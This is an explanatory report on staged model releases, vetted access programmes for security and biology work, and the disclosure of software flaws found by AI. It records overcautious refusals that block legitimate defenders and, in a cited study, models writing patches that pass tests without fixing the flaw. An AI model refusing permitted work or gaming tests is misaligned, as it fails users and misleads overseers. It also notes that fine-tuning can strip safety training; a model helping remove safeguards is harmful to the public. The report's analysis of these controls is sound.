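OpenAI had not published its training data at any stage, so the students who made the copy also built a substitute, OpenWebText, which became a standard resource. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month.

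### Publicity stunt or rehearsal

Many critics called the delay a publicity stunt, since describing a model as too dangerous to release also advertises it. Researchers also objected because, as *How to Share Dangerous AI* noted in 2019, they could not reproduce OpenAI's results without the code and training details.

OpenAI had called the February decision an experiment and said it was unsure the decision was right. By November it had less reason to think the delay was preventing harm, because other developers had released larger models since August. It kept to the plan so that developers of more powerful models would have "a test case of a full staged release process."

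The reply answers the objection that GPT-2 was too weak to be worth withholding, since a rehearsal doesn't require a real emergency. It doesn't establish OpenAI's motives, and a company can want both publicity and practice. The rehearsal produced a reusable legal agreement, several outside studies and some imitators. It gave less evidence of whether a developer would stop a release after a bad result, because OpenAI never cancelled a stage.

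Jack Clark, who worked on the release and later moved to Anthropic, looked back on it in an essay that Willison quotes. Clark still thinks well-founded forecasts of harm eventually come true, but he thinks forecasters have "a poor record" of judging when the harm will happen, on what scale and how severely. If so, a fixed interval between stages is likely to be too long or too short, which is another reason to time the stages by events and test results instead of dates.

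### How the stages have changed

GPT-2's staged release used model size as a rough guide to danger, but size is now a poor guide. Z.AI made GLM-5.3 by further fine-tuning GLM-5.2, without changing the architecture. Yet *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that scores on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3 in Z.AI's own tests. Developers of recent models have more often staged releases by user group, feature or form of access.

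In a private beta, the developer chooses the first users, as with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6. The developer can then widen access as it fixes problems. It can also add features in stages. For example, it might hold back fine-tuning until it can check customers' training examples for attempts to remove safeguards. In both cases, the developer can undo the latest expansion as long as the weights remain secret.

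When a developer hosts a model before releasing its weights, nobody can reverse the release of the weights. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) recommend two conditions for that release. The developer should first offer the model in closed or structured form for long enough without substantial risks or harms emerging. It should then publish the weights only when it has enough confidence that it can manage the risks, including misuse. The largest and most capable models should get the longest and deepest checks before release, because their dangerous capabilities may take time to discover.

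Z.AI followed a short version of this sequence in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, a model it had trained to find security flaws. It delayed the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI co-wrote, report that selected security partners tested the model first, wider hosted access followed, and Z.AI released the weights after the safety evaluations. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, the framework's other co-author, said in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously delayed weights and publicly given safety as the reason.

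Two weeks is enough to run benchmarks and let specialists attack a model, but it is a short time to learn how society responds. Solaiman estimates that substantial research of that kind takes several weeks, months or sometimes years. The limits were also temporary. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for access to their models with the strongest hacking abilities, and can keep that rule indefinitely.

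A model's good record in even a long hosted trial depends partly on controls that disappear when the weights are released. Tse and colleagues note that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training, and that an attacker can get the model itself to write them. Monitoring the hosted version therefore can't replace the worst-case fine-tuning tests in their framework.

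Some developers may prefer to open a model only after something better has replaced it. By then they have a long record of hosted use, and attackers may have equally good alternatives. GPT-2's final stage came close to this, since larger models from other groups were already available. If open models match closed ones on cyber tasks within four to seven months, as AISI found, then opening a year-old model may add little to attackers' abilities on those tasks. But the old model is still as capable as it was, so if a developer withheld it because it could help someone make a biological weapon, that reason lasts until defences improve or the same help becomes available elsewhere. The benefits of opening it also shrink with time, because researchers who want to study current systems get an old one.

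### What a stage can reveal

A staged release is good at exposing problems that are common and quick to appear, but it can easily miss rare ones. Suppose a model causes a serious incident once in every 100,000 user-months (a user-month is one person using it for a month). A beta with 1,000 users would have about a 1% chance of an incident in its first month. With 10 million users, the same model would cause about 100 incidents a month.

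A clean record therefore sets only a loose limit on the risk. If *n* user-months pass without an incident, the upper limit on the incident rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. For the beta, that limit is 3 incidents per 1,000 user-months, or 30,000 a month among 10 million users. Lowering the limit to 1 incident per 100,000 user-months would take about 300,000 user-months without an incident.

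The calculation assumes that the developer notices every incident and that early users behave like later ones, and neither is likely. Chosen partners are probably the people least inclined to misuse a model, and an attacker who expects the weights in two weeks has little reason to try anything on a service that keeps logs. Slow harms, such as a gradual loss of trust in written news, may not show up in any stage. A stage without incidents also doesn't guarantee that the next will have none. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent, so the lack of misuse with a weak model could have meant only that the model wasn't yet useful enough to misuse.

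A more varied group of early users would uncover more. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, choose these users, and that outside audits take place during the release. Auditors could then publish unflattering results with less fear of losing access. The board could broaden the range of legitimate uses that a stage covers, but testers would still have to imitate criminals, who would not apply for early access.

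## Access through a hosted service and for vetted users

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can still restrict it after the last stage of a release and set different rules for different users.

### Lending a tool without giving away the file

Shevlane (2022) named this approach and made the main argument for it in *Structured Access*. Publishing a model's weights gives people a file they can copy, inspect, and run on a suitable computer. A hosted service lets them use the model in certain ways without having the file.

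Shevlane thought that the debate about publishing AI focused too much on which information to withhold. Withholding works well for facts such as medical records, because the holder can share some and keep the rest, but it works badly for technical know-how, because no amount of disclosure enables only good uses. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes gave offensive replies. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users either couldn't run it at all or found a substitute for the code online and had the whole chatbot. Shevlane didn't count GPT-2's staged release as structured access either, since people could download each version.

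Structured access needs two kinds of control. Controls on use limit who may use a system and for what. A developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could leave medical text out of the training data, or vet users and turn away anyone who plans to use it for diagnosis. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from removing those limits or building a copy without them. The developer keeps the weights secret and protects its servers against theft. It also caps the number of queries, because someone with enough of the model's answers could train an imitation.

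Some of these controls can work on a user's own computer. Researchers have designed weights that need a secret key, for example, and others that stop working properly if anyone changes them. Shevlane calls this "an uphill struggle" and recommends it mainly where a hosted service is impractical, such as in self-driving cars, which may lose their internet connection.

### What happens to a request

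Suppose a security engineer wants Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, to check whether attackers could exploit a flaw in software made by the engineer's company. The engineer first needs an account, which ties the request to a customer.

The account comes with usage rules, which can draw distinctions that would be hard to build into a model. When OpenAI first offered GPT-3, it treated some uses, such as picking keywords out of a passage, as generally safe. It banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones, such as writing social media posts, case by case.

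Programs called classifiers then screen requests for signs of dangerous work in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a flagged request usually goes to a less capable model instead of getting no answer. In most Claude applications, Opus 4.8 handles flagged cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 handles flagged biology requests. Customers who connect their own software through the API have to set up this fallback themselves. The engineer may therefore get a weaker answer or a refusal from the second model.

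Anthropic also keeps requests and responses for 30 days by default to look for misuse. A record of many requests may help show why someone is asking about a software flaw, which is hard to tell from a single question. The developer can suspend the account of a user who breaks the rules, tighten the rules for everyone, or withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

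A hosted service also lets a developer sell one model on two sets of terms. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two products in November 2026 with the same underlying model and the same price, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Fable is available to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, on which Anthropic relaxes the safeguards that hinder that work.

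Outside the restricted areas, Fable's users seem to lose little capability. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. For its main cybersecurity tests, Anthropic gives only the Mythos scores, so those figures don't show how much the safeguards lower Fable's performance.

Anthropic first used the arrangement in June 2026 for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At first, only a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers could use Mythos, through Project Glasswing, but Anthropic has since opened it to many more applicants. The arrangement's weakness is that Fable itself has the dangerous capabilities, so the public's protection depends on safeguards that have to work across a very large number of requests.

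### How Anthropic vets security teams

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the current rules for security work. Since October 2026 the programme has had three tiers, all of which include Mythos. The middle tier is named after red teams, specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
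| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks on systems, developing tools for them | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

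Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number, and all applicants describe the work they want to do. For Red Team Access, an established testing firm also needs a recognised credential, such as a recent credit for finding a catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without one can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, describes its services publicly, employs two certified testers and supplies a redacted report, contract or client reference. Anthropic reviews each application for Specialized Access with the US government.

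Approval relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so the usual biology safeguards still apply to an approved security firm. Every tier forbids certain uses, including extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and attacks that cause physical damage. Approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems and independent research such as bug hunting. A firm that wants to use the model on clients' systems needs a second approval, and it can't yet offer a product that lets customers prompt the model themselves.

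Monitoring continues after approval. The programme requires members, except some who already have an exemption, to let Anthropic retain their data. By default, people review activity that automated monitoring flags. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. If an organisation on the API puts more people in the programme than its tier allows, all its workspaces lose access until it is back under the limit.

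The programme's rules give no membership figure. The only sign of its size is a notice that Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand.

### OpenAI's schemes for cybersecurity and biology

In April 2026, OpenAI was expanding its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. These figures are for the planned expansion and aren't a count of active users. OpenAI said the same month that the programme follows the principle that more powerful or permissive capabilities call for stronger vetting and monitoring.

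OpenAI's current cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August. The company's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains how they differ. Daybreak Blue gives approved users a general model (GPT-5.6 Sol at the time) without the outer layer of screening that can block security work on ordinary accounts. Daybreak Red gives them models trained specifically for security, which also refuse fewer requests. Both tiers accept individuals and organisations. OpenAI checks their identity and account security, restricts them to approved uses, requires legal statements from them and monitors what they do.

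OpenAI measured how often each arrangement completed advanced requests, such as developing a chain of attacks or getting round a login.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the screening made almost no difference to these requests, because the model's own training still led it to refuse them. OpenAI chose especially sensitive requests for the test, so the 2.0% doesn't mean that Blue is useless for everyday defence. The test also measured whether a model responded, not how well it did the work. In tests of skill, GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on one that involved turning known flaws into working attacks, but Sol did better on a harder one under the standard limit of 300 turns, or steps. By November OpenAI had a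 newer security model, GPT-6 Cyber, which appears in Anthropic's published comparisons.

OpenAI's biology schemes are for organisations. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers the company's main models to vetted organisations that explain who they are and what they plan to do. A separate model, GPT-Rosalind, is for more advanced work in biology and drug discovery. It began in April 2026 as a preview for selected companies, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) records that eligible organisations worldwide have been able to use it since 11 September. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) listed the conditions at launch: applicants had to work on improving human health, conduct legitimate research and maintain strong security and governance. OpenAI can examine an institution's biosafety controls, which a biologist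 working alone may not have.

### What outside researchers need

Several programmes help scientists pay for ordinary use. According to Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026), the company gives researchers free credits, has supported hundreds of projects and named 20 partner institutions and groups in October 2026. In August 2026, it offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026). But it turns down requests for non-public models under the credits programme because it wants to keep the free, high-volume scheme sustainable.

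That may be all a chemist needs to analyse data. A researcher who studies the model itself also needs a version that doesn't change. Some studies also require fine-tuning, or a way to see the model's internal calculations as it produces an answer. Vetted access doesn't meet these needs. The Cyber Verification Program and Daybreak let users ask the model for more, but not look inside it.

Shevlane suggested ways to provide deeper access without releasing the weights. The developer could check fine-tuning requests and run them on its own servers. A researcher could upload a program that analyses the model's internal workings, which the developer would run before sending back the results. Approved researchers could also examine the model more directly if they agreed not to share anything that would help others copy it. Shevlane left open how much detail is safe to show, such as whether researchers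 could study individual neurons or only the activity of whole layers.

Today the deepest access goes to a few evaluation groups embedded with Anthropic and OpenAI, which leaves out most academics. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) warned that structured access could entrench existing inequalities between research institutions. It recommended a standard procedure for granting access to different companies' models, and suggested that the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers computing power and other tools, might be well placed to set it.

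### When safeguards block defenders

The most common complaint about hosted models is that they refuse legitimate work. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Hugging Face's team had the same problem during a break-in at the company the month before.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged that its safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, but reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Such an average can hide a serious problem for one profession. If security specialists accounted for 40 of every 1,000 sessions, and the safeguards interrupted all 40 and no others, the overall rate would be only 4%.

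Developers can loosen a safeguard that blocks too much. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% in August, while still barring dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology. That figure doesn't show how many of the remaining blocks were justified, or whether the change let through anything dangerous.

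Vetting only partly helps. Anthropic warns approved members that they may still get refusals for permitted work, and in September it told one member to report suspected mistakes through a form (Anthropic, 2026). A two-day wait for approval is short for an application but very long during an attack, so a security team needs to apply before an emergency.

### Privacy and monitoring

Vetted access requires users to place great trust in the developer, though they may have especially good reasons for secrecy. A security team's requests can contain details of unpatched flaws in its own products or of a current break-in. Stored requests give thieves another target and may be read by the developer's staff, but without them the developer loses much of its ability to notice that an approved user has started attacking other people's systems.

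Anthropic is preparing a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer would store prompts and responses on infrastructure it controls, and automated monitoring would run there. This would reduce the risk of a leak from Anthropic, though the customer would still have to accept monitoring. Until the new arrangement is available, some organisations with an exemption can use the models without Anthropic retaining their data.

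### Small and foreign organisations

Formal checks favour organisations that already have the right paperwork. Red Team Access requires background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections. A large bank probably has these already, but a three-person firm may not. Independent researchers can't get past the lowest tier, however skilled they are.

An organisation's location and customers can also keep it from qualifying. According to an October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers the applicant's legal environment, the risk that someone could divert the capability and the risk that a government could compel access to it. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns about misuse are reasonable, but they mean that an honest defender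 may not qualify because of the country it works in.

Developers have tried to reach more defenders by subsidising access and working through security companies. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion for subsidised access, training and support in the United States and abroad. Security companies can also use the restricted models on behalf of customers that have no access themselves. Under OpenAI's arrangement, access stays with the approved partner, which agrees the limits of the work with the customer and reviews the findings. A small hospital could benefit without passing any checks itself, but it would depend on the partner and couldn't use the model to investigate a problem on its own.

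### Impostors and stolen accounts

A criminal can lie on an application, and a real passport doesn't prove what its holder intends to do. Someone else can also misuse an honest applicant's account. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

Anthropic prefers evidence that it can confirm independently, such as an entry in a public register, and usually doesn't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot. Many other requirements protect accounts after approval, because an account with relaxed safeguards is worth stealing. Since September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak members to use hardware security keys, physical devices that prove a login is genuine. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require even users in its lowest tier to use login methods that resist phishing, and will stop accepting long-lived API keys, which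 work for anyone who obtains a copy. Caps on the number of users at each organisation limit how many people there could misuse the model or lose control of an account.

Helton, a security practitioner, compares the system in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* with the checks banks make on their customers. Banks verify identity, learn what normal activity looks like and watch high-risk customers more closely. Doing the same for penetration testers is difficult because their normal activity is to behave like attackers. Helton also questions whether Anthropic's main motive is safety or protection from legal claims after a breach.

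### Who should decide

Even a company with good motives would be deciding which other organisations get powerful tools while making money from selling them. An applicant that Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic will judge the new application too.

Shevlane expected this objection and suggested that governments could set the rules and leave companies to apply them, as shops do when they refuse to sell alcohol to children. Governments could also require a minimum level of access for outside researchers. Another possibility was a shared platform that would host models from many developers and employ experts to make consistent decisions about access. The platform would also help university laboratories, which often can't afford to run a secure service of their own.

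Shevlane also doubted that open release spreads power as widely as its supporters assume. Open release lets each person use a model but gives them no say in how anyone else uses it. Some technologies also mainly strengthen people who already have authority. Making handcuffs widely available doesn't give everyone the power to arrest people, and an employee can't turn workplace surveillance software on the boss. This is a good argument against equating access with democratic control. It is less convincing when a company has wrongly refused a user, since a downloaded model would at least remove the need to ask.

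Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that national AI safety institutes assign each system to one of three tiers and manage the conditions of access. An international standards body would publish the criteria, as the Internet Engineering Task Force does for the internet's technical rules. Toh and Jain prefer this to letting developers classify their own systems, which is quick but lacks independent checks, and to thresholds fixed in law, which they consider slow and crude.

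The lowest tier, for learning, would contain deliberately limited models that anyone could download and use anonymously. The middle tier, for research and development, would require more identification and monitoring as the models became more capable. The top tier would contain the most capable systems. Only vetted organisations could use them, through a service that records their activity and can revoke their access.

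A regulator would rate each system from 1 to 3 on capability, autonomy, the stakes of the field in which people use it, and its purpose and safety record. The highest rating would decide the tier:

*T* = max(*T*<sub>capability</sub>, *T*<sub>autonomy</sub>, *T*<sub>field</sub>, *T*<sub>purpose and safety</sub>)

A tutoring program that could act for long periods without supervision would score 3 on autonomy, which would put it in the top tier even if it scored 1 on everything else. A developer couldn't lower the tier by describing a powerful system as educational.

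The formula doesn't set the boundaries between ratings, and most disputes would be about those boundaries. For example, if the regulator rated the model underlying Fable and Mythos, both would probably fall in the top tier and the public would lose access to Fable. If it rated each product with its safeguards in place, Fable might qualify for a lower tier, but the regulator would have to judge how reliable those safeguards were.

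Toh and Jain accept that their scheme depends on institutions and testing methods that are still young. It would concentrate powerful AI in fewer hands, and it couldn't prevent leaks or stop developers in other countries from publishing their weights. Regulators would also have to cooperate across borders, or a foreign defender might still be refused access, by a government instead of a company.

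## Early access for defenders and the disclosure of flaws found by AI

Vetted access can also give defenders a head start. If a model is unusually good at finding software flaws, its developer can let defenders use it first, so that they can repair their software before attackers get a similar model. This helps only if the repairs reach users by then.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave defenders early access to a new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing, which it launched on 7 April 2026. Selected organisations could use the model, and Anthropic withheld it from everyone else. According to the announcement, Mythos Preview had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected that other developers would soon reach similar capabilities and that some of them would not be careful.

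Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quotes the results of a test that explains Anthropic's concern. The company asked its models to turn known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser into working attacks, called exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 exploits. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old bug that let anyone crash a server running the OpenBSD operating system. OpenBSD's maintainers had released a fix 13 days before the announcement.

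The first partners included Amazon's cloud division, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation. They were to use Mythos Preview to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but hoped to offer models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. In May it still thought that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards. The following month it released Fable 5 with new safeguards.

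Partners also worked under confidentiality agreements that they had requested, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*. The agreements were awkward for a defensive programme because a flaw found by one company may affect many others that use the same software. Anthropic later let partners share findings outside the programme, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

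As with GPT-2, withholding the model was good publicity. Willison acknowledged this but thought the caution was justified, partly because people outside Anthropic had noticed the same change. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, said that AI-written security reports had been obviously poor until about a month earlier, when every open-source project began to receive good ones.

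By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had fixed in total.

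### From 6,202 suspected flaws to 75 patches

The figures for open-source software are more complete. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and high or critical.

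Anthropic projected from this sample that the scan had already turned up nearly 3,900 real flaws of high or critical severity:

6,202 × (1,094 / 1,752) ≈ 3,873

The projection assumes that the 4,450 unassessed flaws resemble the assessed ones. It also relies on the firms' ratings, which the software's maintainers may disagree with. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had scored. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. The sample was small and covered flaws that Anthropic had already made public, so the 51.3% can't simply replace the 62.4% in the projection, but it suggests that the projected 3,873 may be too high.

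By the same date, Anthropic had reported about 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers and had another 827 left to report. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530, or 14%.

### The count in November

In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) concluded that the project was failing. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, and its researcher Patrick Garrity had followed Anthropic's public ledger of findings since it appeared.

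The ledger lets Anthropic show that it has found a flaw without revealing what the flaw is. For each finding that it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description. Nobody can work out the description from the code, and any change to the description would produce a different code. After the embargo, Anthropic publishes the description, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that the description hasn't been altered. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains the procedure.

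On 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries, or 5,276 without duplicates and withdrawn findings. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that 217 of these were marked fixed, maintainers had received 4,866 that were not yet marked fixed, and Anthropic had not yet reported the remaining 193.

The ledger's numbers cover flaws of every severity, while the 530 and 75 from May cover only high and critical ones, so comparing them directly would be wrong. Anthropic's dashboard allows a fairer comparison because it gives totals for all severities. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, preserves the May totals, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals.

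| | High and critical, 22 May | All severities, 22 May | All severities, 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws suspected by the models | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 14% | 6% | 12% |

On this measure, the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled in about five months but remained low. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only 39% of those flaws. Some of the remaining reports were probably duplicates or false alarms, so the true backlog is smaller than the raw count.

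Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 629 flaws as patched on the same day that its ledger marked only 217 of them "fixed". The dashboard counts a flaw as patched once maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The trend also differs greatly between counts. VulnCheck found only 15 new fixes between early September and November, while the dashboard's total rose by 208, from 421 to 629, over roughly the same period. Garrity had noticed the mismatch in September and suspected that Anthropic was not checking the ledger carefully.

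VulnCheck also misread the duplicates in Anthropic's ledger, which rose from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months. Anthropic uses "duplicate" there for two of its own findings that turn out to be the same bug. Garrity took the duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic delayed. The 18 published flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them are better evidence of that.

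### Why fixing takes longer than finding

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still well within the 90-day deadline, some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and the reports were reaching people who already had too much to do. The first reason was much weaker by November, when Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws had passed 90 days without publication and gave their maintainers another 30 days.

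Each report takes skilled work to prepare and to act on. A reviewer has to reproduce the flaw, reassess its severity, check that nobody has already fixed it and write an explanation. The maintainer, often a volunteer, then has to understand the problem and fix it without breaking anything else. Anthropic put the average time to patch a high or critical flaw at two weeks. Several maintainers told the company that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow its reports so they had time to design patches.

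Anthropic's own review also became a bottleneck. By October, the company had more than 29,000 suspected flaws and had reviewed about 6,000 of them by hand, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The new service, OSS Scanner, lets maintainers ask for free scans and sort through the results themselves. Anthropic had also sent unreviewed reports in bulk to projects that asked for them. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reported flaws had gone to maintainers without an outside firm checking them first.

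This gets reports out faster but leaves maintainers to find the false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used data transfer tool, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 in VulnCheck's count, curl had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine. Anthropic's dashboard shows that outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. That rate isn't comparable to curl's results because the firms never saw many of the unreviewed reports, and because it counts a flaw as real even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer sees no reason to fix it.

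On 26 October, the curl project stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws and asked people to file them publicly, because of an "avalanche" of reports (quoted in Cornelißen). The project decided that an embargo on such flaws took more work than it was worth.

Companies that fix their own code can move faster because they don't have to find a volunteer to fix it or negotiate a disclosure date. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a tool Anthropic sells to businesses, customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

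Automatic patching hasn't removed the bottleneck either. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had models from OpenAI and Anthropic write patches for six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing what the program did, and few patches passed. The models often blocked some routes and missed others, or added a check that passed the tests without fixing the underlying flaw. Six hard cases are weak evidence about routine bugs, but they show why a maintainer still has to read a suggested patch closely.

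### Three disclosure policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all follow the usual sequence of reporting a flaw privately, having it repaired and then publishing it, but they disagree about how much control the recipient of the report should have over the publication date.

| | Anthropic, for reports from January 2027 | OpenAI | Google's Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | None fixed | 90 days, then 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028 |
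| Extra time | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress | Open-ended | None in ordinary cases |
| Details after a patch | Usually 30 days later | Usually when the recipient agrees | On the original deadline |
| Flaws already under attack | 7 days, with a possible 7 more | May publish without consent | 7 days |

Anthropic's policy leaves the most room for adjustment within a fixed limit. Anthropic labels findings that came from AI and tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending a large batch of them. If a maintainer disagrees about severity, Anthropic usually accepts the maintainer's view, which can extend the limit for a flaw from 30 days to 45. If a maintainer doesn't respond within 15 days, the policy is to contact an outside coordinator. The new deadlines don't apply to OSS Scanner findings that no human has reviewed.

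OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) gives the vendor or maintainer much more control. OpenAI usually publishes a flaw only with their consent. It may publish without consent if, for example, attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor or maintainer doesn't respond or hasn't acted diligently, or publication is in the public interest. OpenAI left its timelines open because it expected its models to find more complex bugs that would take longer to fix. Open timelines are considerate to maintainers, but they give users no date by which to expect a patch or a warning.

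Project Zero's rules apply to all its findings, whether or not a model found them, and are meant to need no negotiation. Silvanovich reports that the team now finds several flaws a week in software that once yielded a few a year, so it can no longer discuss each case with the vendor. It will publish on schedule without deciding whether the vendor has fixed the flaw. The new rules also give users less time to install a late patch before details of the flaw appear. In an example from Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a patch released on day 83 under the old rules meant that details appeared on day 113. They now appear on day 90.

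### Is 90 days too long or too short?

The case for shorter deadlines rests on the risk that someone else will find the flaw during the embargo. This happened with a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that the security firm Calif found the flaw using GPT-5.6 Sol, and that another firm, Wiz, found it independently. If two defenders can find the same flaw at about the same time, an attacker probably can too.

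The PHP case also supports the other side. OpenAI, PHP's maintainers, Wiz, Cloudflare and others spent about two months preparing fixes and protections before the flaws became public, roughly twice as long as a 30-day deadline allows, even with far more help than most projects get. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that OpenAI used the experience to develop a five-stage response plan in which maintainers decide who learns about a flaw first.

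When Project Zero consulted vendors about cutting the deadline at once, they objected that publishing a flaw before its patch exists reveals it to every attacker. They also warned that vendors might fix a minor bug with a deadline before a serious one that has none, or give up on a limit they thought they could never meet. Silvanovich accepted that waiting still had some short-term benefit, so the limit will fall in steps.

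Whether a shorter disclosure deadline protects users better depends on how quickly attackers rediscover flaws and how many patches miss the deadline. As an invented example, suppose attackers have a 5% chance each month of finding any given unpatched flaw. If maintainers always finished on the last day of a 90-day deadline, attackers would find about 143 of every 1,000 flaws before the patch. With a 30-day deadline that everyone meets, they would find 50. But any flaw still unpatched on day 30 becomes public and known to attackers, so the shorter deadline leaves users worse off if more than about 98 of the 1,000 patches miss it. If the monthly chance of rediscovery were 20%, that threshold would rise to 360.

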